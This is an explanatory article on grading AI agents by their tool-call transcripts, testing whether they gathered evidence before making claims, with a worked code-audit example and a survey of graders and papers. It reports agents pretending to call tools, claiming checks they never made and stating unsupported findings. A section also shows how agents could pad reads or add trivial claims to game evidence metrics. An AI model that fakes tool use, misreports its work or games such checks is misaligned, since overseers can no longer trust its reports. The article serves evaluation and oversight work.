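# Grading an AI agent's process from its tool-call transcript: did it gather evidence before making claims?

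## What a transcript shows and why graders look at it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It opens files, searches the web or runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The software around the model records these steps in a transcript. Testers can score the final answer, or they can read the transcript to see how the agent reached it. They often check whether the agent looked at relevant evidence before it stated its findings.

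Suppose an agent audits a small web application for security flaws. It lists the files, opens the settings file and the main page handler, and then reports that `db.py` puts user input straight into its database queries, which would let an attacker run commands on the database. The report is correct, and a grader who compares it with a list of known flaws will mark it correct. But the agent never opened `db.py`, and no search or command returned any of its contents. The agent guessed from the file name, because it had learned in training that files with such names often contain this flaw. On the next application, where the programmer wrote the queries safely, the same agent may file the same report and be wrong, and someone who reads only the two reports can't tell which is correct.

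Tenure's *Two AI judges scored our agent's answer 0.85* describes a real case in which two leading models graded an agent's answer and gave it 0.85. The agent had never opened the document its answer depended on, and had claimed that the document did not exist. The graders saw only the final answer, so they could not know whether the agent had checked.

A transcript is the complete, ordered record of the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer in one run. A tool call is one request by the agent to a tool. The software logs each call with its arguments and result. A claim is a statement of fact or of completed work that the agent makes in its answer or report. Outcome grading scores the final answer or the final state of the environment. Process grading uses the transcript to score how the agent got there.

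Outcome grading is often enough to expose a false claim. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, and a grader can query the database. In the code audit, the grader can check the agent's claim against the list of known flaws. This check confirms that the claim is true, but it doesn't show whether the agent had any grounds for making it.

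### Three records of one run

A transcript can contain three accounts of what the agent did: the tool log, the agent's stated reasoning, and the agent's description of its work. They deserve different amounts of trust.

The environment writes the tool log. When the agent asks to read `db.py`, the software fetches the file and records both the request and the contents. The agent doesn't write the reply, so it can only get a successful read of `db.py` into the log by reading the file. That makes the log the hardest of the three accounts to falsify, provided that the agent cannot edit it and the grader takes entries from the log itself, not from text that resembles a log. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, observed an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini model pretending to use a code interpreter to add up some scores. A grader who skims the agent's messages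 could mistake this for a real calculation, but a program that counts logged calls would not count it, because no call was logged.

The log shows what the agent saw, but not how the agent used it. If the agent reads a two-thousand-line file and then reports a finding, the log entry for that read is the same whether the finding is based on line 40 or on a guess. The log also doesn't show what the model already knew from training, which is how the agent in the example could name a flaw in a file it had not seen.

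Many models write working notes before they call a tool or give an answer. A note such as "check how `db.py` builds its queries" can state a motive that the log doesn't record, but it may not match what actually produced the answer. Gritta and colleagues list the faithfulness of reasoning among the things that are hard to verify in an agent.

An agent usually describes its own work at the end, with a statement such as "I reviewed all twelve files." This is a claim about the work rather than the code, and it needs support like any other claim. Deployed agents sometimes describe checks they never made. A grader can test the statement against the tool log, which in the audit above would show that the agent opened two files.

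### Where "evidence before claims" comes from

The phrase "evidence before claims" comes from *Superpowers*, a free collection of written instructions for coding agents that Jesse Vincent launched on 9 October 2025. An agent loads each instruction file, or "skill", when the task requires it. The phrase appears in the skill *verification-before-completion*, whose core principle is "Evidence before claims, always."

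The skill was originally in the GitHub repository obra/superpowers ("obra" is Vincent's account name). By 12 October 2025, according to the release notes of Superpowers (2026), the project had moved its skills into a separate repository, obra/superpowers-skills. That repository also holds a copy of this skill, so the rule probably dates from the collection's first weeks, possibly from its launch.

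The skill sets out five steps for an agent that is about to announce success:

1. Identify the command that would prove the claim.
2. Run that command, in full and afresh.
3. Read the whole output, including the exit code (the number by which a program signals success or failure) and the count of failures.
4. Verify that the output confirms the claim. If it does not, report the actual state.
5. Only then make the claim, together with the evidence.

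A table in the skill pairs common claims with the evidence that each one needs. Some of its rows, in paraphrase:

| Claim | Evidence required | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Test output with no failures | An earlier run, or "should pass" |
| The build succeeds | A build command that exits with code 0 | A clean result from a style checker |
| The bug is fixed | A test of the original symptom that passes | A change to the code |
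| Another agent finished its part | Changes visible in version control | That agent's report of success |

The last row applies the ranking from the previous section: the environment's record counts, and the agent's description of itself does not.

The skill cites 24 "failure memories" as grounds for the rule, including undefined functions that shipped and a user who told the agent "I don't believe you". These are a developer's own working notes. They show why someone would write such a rule, but not how often agents make false claims with and without it.

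The skill is an instruction to agents. Its "gate function" is a paragraph of text that the agent reads, and nothing stops an agent that ignores it. It becomes a test when somebody compares transcripts with it, but a transcript records only two of the five steps directly, the run as an entry in the tool log and the claim as a message. The other three, identifying the right command, reading the output and judging whether it supports the claim, happen inside the model. A grader can see that the output came back and check whether it agrees with the claim, but can only infer whether the agent took it in.

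Vincent's project has made this conversion for several of its skills. In May 2026, his pull request *Lift drill into superpowers as evals/ harness*, posted as obra (2026), moved a testing program named Drill into the main repository. Drill runs a coding agent through a scenario and applies fixed assertions to the record, such as whether the agent loaded a given skill or called a given tool. A model judge, which is a language model, then reads the transcript and scores it against additional criteria. One scenario, in which the agent builds a small program, also requires that the program's tests pass and that the agent saved its work in at least four steps, so it tests both process and outcome. The scenarios described in the pull request cover other skills, such as test-driven development and code review.

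skills.sh's *skill-comply* generalises the idea. The tool takes any file of instructions and generates from it the sequence of actions that an obedient agent would perform. It runs an agent under prompts that support the instructions, then under neutral prompts, then under prompts that compete with them. A language model matches the logged tool calls to the expected steps, and ordinary code checks that they came in the right order.

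### The dispute over grading the path

Anthropic advises against testing whether an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, though its guide says test designers tend to want this. Anthropic found such tests "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not foresee, and these good solutions then fail. It says grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation includes a standard check of the kind Anthropic advises against, in which the agent passes if it made every required call, made no forbidden call, and made any listed sequence of calls in order.

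The guide gives examples of things that test designers failed to foresee. On a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, but it failed the test as written. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the same model first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent, the score rose to 95%. The case shows how an over-exact condition can lower a score, and a prescribed path adds more conditions. It isn't direct evidence against process grading, though, because the faulty grader was checking answers, not paths.

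Anthropic also warns about one-sided tests. A team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple, in its web search tests for its Claude chat product. A rule that requires a minimum amount of evidence-gathering has the same weakness if nothing discourages unnecessary searches.

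A tester can also expose luck without looking at the path by running the agent again. The guide describes a measure that counts a task as passed only if several attempts all succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). This works well against luck that varies from run to run, but less well against the agent in the opening example, which may make the same correct guess about `db.py` every time. To catch that agent by outcomes alone, the tester needs other applications in which the usual guess is wrong.

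Anthropic still sees some use for process evidence. Its guide has a sample configuration for an agent that repairs a login flaw, which includes a check that the agent read a file in the login directory, edited a file and ran the tests. Anthropic included this sample to show the range of available graders, and says that in practice most coding evaluations rely on unit tests and a rubric for code quality. For research agents, it recommends checking that the retrieved sources support the claims. It also tells teams to read transcripts regularly to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

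Gritta and colleagues consider different uses of agents, in medicine, finance, law and infrastructure. Their position paper, from Huawei's research laboratories and University College London, appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They argue that a correct answer in these fields can hide a process that nobody would approve. The agent may take the answer from a search snippet without opening the source, or from an abstract without reading the paper. It may recall an outdated fact from training, or make two errors that cancel out. A medical assistant might recommend a plausible treatment on an invented rationale, and a doctor would have no reason to doubt it until a patient came to harm. Outcome grading also needs a known answer, and in some fields the answer changes over time or does not exist yet. The habits of looking things up and calculating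 properly, however, carry over from one task to the next.

Their remedy is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the transcript. They recommend that domain experts write it alongside each task. The compliance score is the share of questions that a model judge answers yes, and a weighted version penalises high-risk omissions more. The questions are largely independent, so an agent that fails an early step can still score on later ones. For their trial, the researchers wrote the checklists themselves, for 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and for five new tasks of their own. They ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 served as the judge, and its verdicts matched human annotations on about 96% of the checklist questions for GAIA and 98% of those for the new tasks.

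One of the new tasks asked for the total points scored by all Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a certain race. The o3-mini agent didn't check the race calendar, made up the wrong race and scored 25 out of 100 for compliance. The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 97 but still got the answer wrong because of a reasoning error. On the GAIA questions, o3-mini had much lower weighted compliance than GPT-4.1-mini (44.3 against 70.2) but higher accuracy (40.0% against 33.3%). With only 15 questions, that accuracy gap is a single answer, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. The authors call the study small and say its tasks may not resemble the critical work that motivates it.

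The GPT-4.1 agent looked up the race, the results and the drivers' ages, and it gave the correct total, 46. It failed one of the 12 checklist questions because it added up the points itself instead of calling the code interpreter. It would have scored 92 with equal weights, but it scored 84 because Gritta and colleagues had given that step a high weight. By Anthropic's argument, the agent took a valid route that the designer chose to forbid, and the deduction doesn't measure the quality of its work. Gritta and colleagues leave open whether the agent should have used a calculator. They argue that the protocol made the step mandatory, and that whoever is responsible for a critical system needs to know when the agent departs from protocol, even when no harm follows. Both sides agree that a checklist should allow different routes, but they disagree about how much a skipped step matters when the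 answer is right. That depends partly on how often runs that skip the evidence end in wrong answers, and on whether agents answer any better when they have to fetch the evidence.

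## How the checks are built, with a worked example

To check whether an agent gathered evidence before making claims, the grader converts the log to a standard form, labels each tool call, lists the claims in the agent's report, links each claim to the calls that bear on it, and applies one or more rules to reach a verdict. Testers make choices at every stage that can change the verdict. To show how, this section uses an invented audit of 12 calls, in which the agent looks for places where an attacker could slip commands into an application's database queries.

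| Call | Action | Label | Evidence, narrow definition | Evidence, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the directory | list | no | yes |
| 2 | Search for `execute(` | search | yes | yes |
| 3 | Read `db.py` | read | yes | yes |
| 4 | Read `db.py` again | read | yes | yes |
| 5 | Read `routes.py` | read | yes | yes |
| 6 | Run the tests | test | no | yes |
| 7 | Read the changelog | read | yes | yes |
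| 8 | Write a to-do note | write | no | no |
| 9 | Draft the report | write | no | no |
| 10 | Search for `escape` | search | yes | yes |
| 11 | Edit the report | write | no | no |
| 12 | Submit | submit | no | no |

The draft in call 9 makes four claims:

1. `db.py` builds its queries by joining user input to the query text.
2. `routes.py` passes raw user input to `db.py`.
3. `admin.py` has the same flaw as `db.py`.
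4. The application has no helper function for escaping input, which means neutralising characters that have a special meaning in a query.

The agent had read the code behind the claims about `db.py` and `routes.py`. It had never opened `admin.py` and had seen only one line of it, in the results of its first search. It didn't look for an escaping helper until call 10, after it had already written in the draft that there was none.

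### Normalising the log and labelling the calls

Agent frameworks write their logs in different formats, so the grader first converts every call into a record with the same fields:

```
call = { number, turn, tool, arguments, result, succeeded }
```

A turn is one response from the model and can contain several calls, so the conversion has to pair each call with the right result. *IdeaTrail* (2026), which describes a dataset of agent runs on scientific ideation, reports 723 runs in which a call identifier appeared more than once, in one case 36 times. A program that relies on identifiers being unique within a run can attach results to the wrong calls without any error message. In the audit, such a mix-up could count a file as read when the agent had failed to open it.

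The grader also has to decide which calls to count. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) counts every attempted call, including malformed and rejected ones, except the final submission. That makes sense for measuring how much an agent did. But a rejected read shows the agent nothing, so a check on evidence should count only successful reads. Pydantic's Python library for testing agents has a setting for whether failed calls count.

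Labelling is easy when each tool does one thing, as `read_file` does. Many coding agents instead work through a command line, where the same tool can print a file, overwrite it or run the tests, so the grader has to interpret each command. *Interpreting Coding Agents* describes a program that sorts calls into ten core categories and records whether a read opened a file or scrolled further through one. Without that distinction, an agent that views a thousand-line file a hundred lines at a time appears to have made ten reads. In the AgentLens system, the label can also depend on the context of the call.

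Some calls have no obvious label. A directory listing shows the agent which files exist, and a test run shows how the application behaves, but neither shows the code that the agent's report is about. A tester could reasonably count these calls as evidence-gathering (the broad definition in the table) or leave them out (the narrow one).

### Finding the claims and linking them to sources

The grader needs three things for each claim:

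```
claim = { text, written_at, sources }
```

`written_at` is the call where the claim first appears, which is call 9 for all four claims in the audit. `sources` lists what the agent would have to examine to support the claim. If the agent fills in a form with a separate field for each finding and file, ordinary code can extract both. If it writes free text, a model judge usually splits the text into claims, and the judge will make some errors.

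The next step collects the calls that bear on the claim:

```
links(claim) = successful calls that returned content
               from something in claim.sources
```

For `db.py` this gives calls 3 and 4, and for `routes.py` call 5. For `admin.py` it gives call 2, because the search results included one line from the file. One line may not be enough to support a claim about the whole file, so a careful grader records that the agent saw only that line. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent whose notes make a similar distinction between finding a candidate and reading the exact record.

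That agent keeps a ledger of its enquiries. Each entry records the agent's question, the tool and arguments it used, the response, and the call's identifier. When the agent is ready to act, it summarises its grounds by marking each point as supported, missing or violated and citing the calls it relied on. The grader then doesn't have to work out which calls relate to which points. The marks are still the model's own assessment, so they deserve no more trust than the agent's other descriptions of its work. Code can confirm that the cited calls exist and came early enough, but not that their contents support the point.

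A model judge can also handle the whole task at once. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score coding transcripts from 1 to 5 on four criteria. One criterion, which they call grounding, is whether the agent's claims and edits rest on things it had already seen in the run. They estimated that judging 38,382 transcripts this way would cost about $2,750, or seven cents each. A program that computed their purely structural measures took 43 milliseconds per transcript on a single processor core. The structural measures don't examine claims, but the difference in cost explains why testers like rules that code can apply.

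### The four rules

The ordering rule compares times:

```
ordering(claim) = pass if some call in links(claim)
                  returned its result before claim.written_at
```

The claims about `db.py`, `routes.py` and `admin.py` pass, because calls 2 to 5 all came before the draft. The claim about the escaping helper fails, because the agent wrote it in call 9 and didn't search for a helper until call 10. If `written_at` were based only on the submitted report, the claim would be dated to call 12 and pass. That rule would be more lenient to agents that draft first and check afterwards, which is a sensible way to work if they correct any errors they find.

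The formula uses the time of the result because agents often send several calls at once. In *IdeaTrail*, the median message that called any tools contained three calls. If an agent sends a read and a draft in the same batch, it wrote the draft without seeing the file. A rule based on the order of the calls would miss this if the read came first in the log.

Published ordering checks are usually simpler than the formula. LangChain is a toolkit for building agents, and a version for the Elixir programming language has a function that checks whether one named tool ran before another, such as "search" before "answer". The audit would pass a check that a search came before the draft, because call 2 was a search. But call 2 searched for `execute(`, which has no bearing on whether an escaping helper exists.

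The coverage rule measures how much of the necessary material the agent examined:

```
coverage(claim) = sources examined / sources required
                  (pass if this equals 1)
```

To examine a file, the agent has to open it. The `admin.py` claim fails because the agent saw only a search snippet. There is no file to open for the claim about the missing helper, so the grader has to list the searches that would count as a proper check. If one search for `escape` is enough, the claim passes on coverage even though it fails on ordering.

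| Claim | Linked calls | Ordering | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db.py` joins input to queries | 3, 4 | pass | pass |
| `routes.py` passes raw input | 5 | pass | pass |
| `admin.py` has the same flaw | 2 | pass | fail |
| No escaping helper exists | 10 | fail | pass, if one search is enough |

The last two rules ignore individual claims and look at the transcript as a whole:

```
source_count   = number of distinct sources opened
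evidence_share = evidence-gathering calls / all calls
```

The agent read files four times but opened only three different ones (`db.py`, `routes.py` and the changelog), so its source count is 3. A grader that counts only sources linked to a claim would get 2, because the changelog supports none of the four claims. If the check required at least three sources, the agent would pass under the first count and fail under the second.

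The evidence share depends even more on definitions. If only reads and searches count as evidence-gathering, six of the 12 calls qualify (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10), and the share is 50%. If the directory listing and the test run also count, the share is 8/12, or 67%. A tester who requires at least 60% would fail the agent under the narrow definition and pass it under the broad one.

The shares also depend on the denominator. *Interpreting Coding Agents* leaves out the final submission, and doing the same here raises the two shares to 55% and 73%. If the grader considers only the eight calls before the draft, because later evidence can't have informed it, the shares are 63% and 88%. *IdeaTrail* separates searches within local files from reading and web retrieval, so under its scheme only the four reads would count, or 33% of all calls.

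### Combining the rules

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders. Binary scoring requires every grader to pass, weighted scoring requires the combined score to reach a threshold, and hybrid scoring mixes the two.

The audit fails under binary scoring, because one claim fails on coverage and another on ordering. Now suppose the tester gives the four rules equal weight and sets the pass mark at 0.8. Three of the four claims pass on ordering, which gives 0.75, and three of the four pass on coverage, which gives another 0.75. The agent meets a requirement of three sources and scores 1 for that. The evidence share, with its 60% threshold, contributes 0 or 1:

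```
narrow definition: (0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625   fail
broad definition:  (0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875   pass
```

The report passes comfortably under the broad definition, even though half of its claims lacked proper support when the agent wrote them, because general activity can offset missing evidence for specific claims in the weighted score. A hybrid avoids this if the tester requires every claim to pass the ordering and coverage rules and uses the other two rules only to rank the reports that pass.

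### How GroundEval scores a claim of absence

The claim that the helper is missing is the hardest of the four to check. A search for `escape` would not find a function called `sanitize` or `quote_value`, so an agent could search, find nothing and still be wrong. Someone has to decide which places an adequate check would cover. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a system that makes this decision explicit. That system is the software behind the case that Tenure described.

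GroundEval scores each run against a contract, a file that lists what the agent must check, which evidence it may use and what time limits apply. To produce one, a tester runs the agent normally while an adapter records its tool calls and drafts a contract from them. A program rejects malformed drafts, such as one for a question about absence that lists no places to search. A person then reviews and corrects the rest. The contract specifies conditions without prescribing a sequence of tool calls, so it avoids much of the rigidity that Anthropic dislikes in tests of exact call sequences.

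Once the contract is fixed, ordinary code does the scoring, and the same transcript always receives the same score. If the score changes after a model update, the tester knows that the change came from the agent and not the grader. The contract still depends on the judgement of the person who approves it, and a badly chosen list of places to look will produce the same wrong score every time. Flynt acknowledges that a contract drafted from a single run includes only what that run touched. This is a problem for claims of absence, because the draft is most likely to omit the places where the agent failed to look, and the reviewer has to notice and add them.

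GroundEval has three kinds of question, and the one for absence is called Silence. It works as follows:

1. The tester specifies a trigger and the response that should follow it, for example a customer complaint that reaches management and a written review of what went wrong.
2. The software scans a log of events for triggers with no matching response within a set time.
3. For each one, it records that the response is absent and lists the places an agent should search before saying so.
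4. It asks the agent whether the response exists. It mixes in cases where the answer is yes, so that an agent can't do well by always saying no.
5. It scores the answer, and separately scores the path, largely by how many of the listed places the agent searched.

The combined score is

```
score = (w_a × answer + w_t × trajectory) × (1 − v)²
```

where `trajectory` is the score for the path and `v` is the rate of violations, such as opening a document that the person in the question had no permission to see, or one that did not exist at the time. For Silence questions the weights are 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the path, because anyone can say "no" and the difficulty lies in justifying it. The last factor punishes violations severely. A violation rate of 25% cuts the score to 56% of its value, and a rate of 50% cuts it to a quarter.

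In the case Tenure described, the question was whether someone had created a certain page in a company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The contract listed eleven items to search, including the page itself. The agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never fetched the page and said it did not exist. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the path, so its combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same answer 0.9 and 0.85. The GroundEval score of 0.000 in the paper's abstract is the answer score alone.

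The comparison is less fair to the judges than it looks, because they received only the question and the agent's prose, while GroundEval had the log and the correct answer. Any grader with an answer key would have marked this answer wrong without looking at the path. Flynt's main argument concerns correct answers that rest on invalid evidence, yet the agent got the answer wrong in all three of the paper's worked examples. In one of them, the agent committed seven violations by opening off-limits meeting transcripts, and scored 0 for its answer and 0.384 for its path. With a weight of 0.6 on the path, that gives 0.230 before any penalty. Flynt reports the same figure after the penalty, which raises a doubt about the arithmetic.

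Flynt tested the same model on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people, nine software systems and 22,530 events. In a second run, the model received only the questions, without tools or documents.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answer score, no tools | Answer score, with tools | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: did something happen? | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |
| Perspective: what could this person have known? | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
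| Counterfactual: did one event cause another? | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |

The model scored better by guessing than by searching on both the Silence questions and the questions about causes. Flynt notes that the guesses on Silence questions were close to chance. The figures show that an agent can search badly and then give a confident wrong answer, which is the behaviour the path score is meant to expose. They don't show that tools make agents worse in general, because they cover only one model, one invented company and a few dozen questions of each kind. The averages also don't show whether the runs with better path scores had better answers.

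A contract for the escaping helper in the audit might require searches for `escape`, `sanitize` and `quote`. The agent ran only one of these searches, so its coverage would fall from 1 to 0.33, and the claim would fail on both rules.

### What ready-made graders offer

Anthropic's sample configuration for the login repair contains one line on evidence: `{tool: read_file, params: {path: "src/auth/*"}}`. The asterisk stands for any file name, so a single read anywhere in that folder appears to satisfy it. The configuration doesn't specify the order of the read, the edit and the test run, so an agent that edited first and read afterwards would pass. It tracks the number of tool calls but sets no minimum.

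Two other parts of Anthropic's guide come closer to checking claims. In its customer-service example, a model judge must confirm that the agent's reply is grounded in the results of a policy look-up. For research agents, the guide recommends "coverage checks", which test whether the answer contains certain key facts. The coverage rule in this section tests whether the agent opened the sources, so an agent could pass one and fail the other.

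Microsoft's grader can express ordering and coverage together. To require that an agent reads `admin.py` before it creates the report, a tester could write:

```
- type: tool-calls
  config:
    sequence:
      - name: "^view$"
        path: "(^|/)admin\\.py$"
      - name: "^create$"
        path: "report\\.md$"
```

The audit would fail this test, as it should. The symbols around the file names prevent false matches. The software accepts partial matches by default, so a bare `admin.py` would also match `old_admin.py`. Sequence rules match a call when the agent makes it, before the result is known, so a failed read could still count. Another option requires a call before a given step, but what counts as a step depends on the software that produced the log. If the log has no turn markers, the grader treats the whole transcript as step 0, so even a call at the end counts as early.

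A more basic limit of a configuration like this is that the tester must name the files in advance, and so must already know where the flaws are. If the agent reports a flaw in a file the tester didn't name, no rule applies to that claim. The coverage formula avoids this problem because it takes its list of sources from the agent's report, but it needs the claim-extraction step that these graders leave out.

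OpenAI's approach is more general. Its *Trace grading* defines the practice as assigning structured scores or labels to the log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning. A developer opens a log in the OpenAI dashboard, creates a grader with their own criteria and runs it on many logs at once. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests questions such as whether the agent picked the right tool, whether it broke an instruction or safety policy, and whether it handed the task to another agent when it should have. None of the suggested questions covers whether the agent gathered evidence before making claims, so a developer who wants to check this has to write the criterion themselves.

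OpenAI is also closing the platform that includes trace grading. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* presented trace grading as a new feature of its Evals product, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the product's end on 3 June 2026. Existing evaluations became read-only at the end of October, and OpenAI plans to shut the platform down on 30 November. The notice doesn't mention trace grading by name. It directs users to Promptfoo, a testing tool whose documentation lists checks for the tools an agent used, their arguments, their order and the number of steps.

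### Where a numeric minimum comes from

Several products let testers set a minimum number of calls. UiPath's *Tool Call Count* accepts conditions such as "at least three searches" and scores them either all-or-nothing or by the proportion met. AgentEvals' *Tool Trajectory* also has a minimum for each tool, and Microsoft's grader can require a set number of matching calls. The audit would satisfy "at least four reads", even though two of its four reads were of the same file.

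We found no published suite that sets a minimum evidence share, though one may exist, so we have no published figure whose derivation or validation we can examine. We made up the audit's 60% threshold for this example.

AgentScope's OpenJudge collection includes two graders that penalise repetition. One measures information gain and rewards results that differ from earlier ones, so the second read of `db.py` would lower the score, although it raises the evidence share. The other compares all pairs of calls and deducts points for similar ones. The audit has 66 pairs and one exact repeat, so it would score 1 − 1/66, or 0.98. AgentScope reports how well 12 of its graders, all of which rely on a language model, agree with human preferences, but it gives no such figure for these two or for their default thresholds.

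The closest published relative of a minimum share comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to pick good transcripts for training coding agents. One of their seven measures concerns how far into the run the agent makes its first successful edit:

```
u = steps before the first edit / all steps
d = max(0, 0.2 − u, u − 0.5)
score = exp(−d² / 0.08)
```

An agent gets full marks if it makes that edit between 20% and 50% of the way through, and loses marks gradually on either side. The lower limit resembles a minimum for evidence-gathering, since an agent that edits straight away can't have looked at much. The upper limit penalises an agent for looking too long. In the audit, the first write is the to-do note in call 8, with seven of the 12 steps before it, so u = 0.58 and the score is 0.92. If the grader ignores the note and starts from the draft, the score is 0.71. The agent loses marks in both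 cases for gathering evidence too long before writing, which suggests that limits meant for repairing code don't suit a task that is mostly reading.

Li and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20% and 50%. They tested the timing measure as a whole by pairing successful and failed runs on the same task, and kept it because it scored the successful run higher more often than chance. This doesn't show that 20% and 50% are the right limits. Nearly all of the 38,382 successful runs they considered scored close to 1 on the measure (the average was 0.978), and it has a weight of only 5% in their total score. Models trained on the transcripts with the highest total scores solved 27.6% of a standard set of programming problems, against 24.8% for models trained on a random selection, but Li and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't test the timing measure separately.

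Li and colleagues also tried a measure that is closer to an evidence share. It divides the run into thirds and calculates, for each third, the ratio of exploratory steps (thinking, reading and searching) to steps that write files or run commands. An agent scores 1 if this ratio never rises from one third to the next, and 0 otherwise. The measure favoured the successful run in 52.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They dropped it because, when they included it, 99.9% of the roughly 1,000 top-ranked transcripts had the same pattern, and they wanted more variety.

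A single minimum would also have to suit very different kinds of work. In the *IdeaTrail* dataset, where agents develop scientific ideas from the literature, reading and web retrieval make up 87.7% of all calls. An agent with that profile would rarely fall below a 60% minimum. In the code audit, the agent meets the same minimum only if the directory listing and the test run both count as evidence.

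## What follows from the rules alone: gaps that need no experiment

An agent can pass an evidence check with an unsupported claim in its report (a false pass), or fail one despite having good grounds for everything it wrote (a false fail). Some of these errors follow from how the rules are defined. A tester can use a single example to show that such an error is possible, without running an agent, but can't tell from the rules alone how often it happens.

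### What a logged read establishes

If the log shows a successful read of `db.py` before a claim about `db.py`, then the software returned some text from that file before the agent wrote the claim. The text may still be irrelevant to the claim, and the agent may not have understood or used it.

A judge can test relevance by comparing the text with the claim, but understanding is harder to test. *GameReplica* (2026), a benchmark in which agents observe a video game and then build a copy, warns that the number of screenshots measures how much an agent observes, not how much it understands. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6 with 49 calls, while Deepseek-Flash scored 4.0 with 288. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, describes a run in which the agent checked the rendered scene 13 times, reached the 80-step limit and had a recall of 0 for movable objects. In another run, the agent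 made four checks, stopped at step 19 and had a recall of 1. *SceneActBench* chose these runs because they were easy to read, so they don't show how common either pattern is, but they do show that many observations don't guarantee a good result.

Whether the agent used the text depends on what it would have written if the file had been different, and a transcript contains only one version of the file. A tester can make the queries in `db.py` safe and run the agent again. If the agent still reports the flaw, it probably didn't base the claim on the file, although it may have read the new code and misunderstood it. This test requires extra runs and works only for sources the tester can change.

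### Passing without evidence

The evidence share is the easiest of the four rules to satisfy with useless work. If E of an agent's N calls gather evidence, and the agent adds x more evidence-gathering calls, both numbers rise by x. To reach a threshold t, the agent needs

```
(E + x) / (N + x) ≥ t
x ≥ (tN − E) / (1 − t)
```

In the 12-call audit, six calls count as evidence under the narrow definition. To meet a 60% threshold, the agent needs x = (7.2 − 6) / 0.4 = 3 more evidence calls. It can reach 9/15, or 60%, by reopening the changelog three times, even though its claim about `admin.py` still rests on one line from a search. An 80% threshold would take 18 unnecessary reads and a 90% threshold 48, but an agent can make such calls with little effort.

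The agent can also raise its share of evidence-gathering calls by making fewer other calls. If it skips the to-do note and the test run, six of its ten calls are evidence-gathering and it passes, although it has checked less.

A tester can make padding harder by counting only the first read of each file. That lowers E to 5 in the audit, and the agent then needs six more calls, each to a file it hasn't opened. Padding is still possible, because most projects contain plenty of irrelevant files. Linking each claim to the calls that bear on it, as the coverage rule does, works better. Irrelevant reads then don't raise the score, and the claim about `admin.py` fails however many other files the agent opens.

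An agent can instead raise its score by adding trivial claims. Three of the audit's four claims pass on coverage, or 75%. If the agent adds four trivial claims about files it has read, such as "`db.py` imports a database library", seven of eight pass, or 88%. The tester can prevent this by requiring every claim to pass, but a report with no claims would also meet that requirement. To catch an agent that says too little, the tester needs a list of what the report should cover, which is part of an answer key.

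Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, address the same problem in a system that links a research agent's stated ideas to the experiments that test them. They list five ways in which an agent that knew the criteria could game them:

- state many trivial hypotheses;
- present information from tool results as its own insight;
- cite its earlier thoughts as evidence;
- admit errors without changing the work;
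- avoid any prediction that could turn out wrong.

Their main defence is to give credit for what the agent writes only when it is linked to an action the agent carried out. To counter the last tactic, they count every experiment the agent launches, whether or not the agent stated what it expected. Each statement their system extracts must also include an exact quotation, which a program finds in the step where the statement first appeared. An agent therefore can't claim afterwards that it had predicted a result, as long as the surrounding software, rather than the agent, writes the log. But a matching quotation proves only that the text was present, and a language model still decides which statement and action belong together. The agents in their data didn't know about the criteria, so nobody has yet tested how well the defences work against an agent that does.

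A source count can also count copies of one report as separate sources. If a research agent opens three news sites that reprint the same agency report, its source count is 3, but an error in the report will appear on all three. A program can compare the texts and count near-identical ones as a single source, but it will miss a version that a journalist rewrote. It may also count two laboratories as one source if they measured the same quantity independently but described the result in the same standard phrase.

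A grader that counts only successful calls can still wrongly pass an agent whose read failed, if it doesn't recognise the failure. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), which defines process measures for comparing agents, counts a call as failed only if there is explicit evidence of failure. This rule catches ordinary error messages, but some websites return a login page with a status code that signals success, and a program that checks only the code will record a successful read.

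Truncation is harder to notice because the read did succeed. Suppose the agent opens `admin.py`, which has 900 lines, and the tool returns only the first 200. If the agent then reports a flaw on line 640, the claim passes on coverage because the agent opened the file. The grader can fix this by recording which lines the tool returned and requiring them to include the lines the claim is about. For a claim that something is absent, the agent would need to have received the whole file. Even then, the log may contain text that the model could no longer see when it wrote the claim, because some agent software deletes or summarises old tool results during long runs.

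### Failing with evidence

A failed check means only that the grader found no qualifying call in the available log. The agent may have received the evidence another way or collected it in a form the rule doesn't count.

| What happened | Why the agent fails | Repair | What the repair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file was already in the prompt or in the agent's memory | There is no read call | Treat the prompt and memory as text returned before call 1 | The file may have changed since |
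| A helper agent read the file | The main log contains only the helper's summary | Add the helper's log to the main one | The summary may be wrong or leave out the relevant lines |
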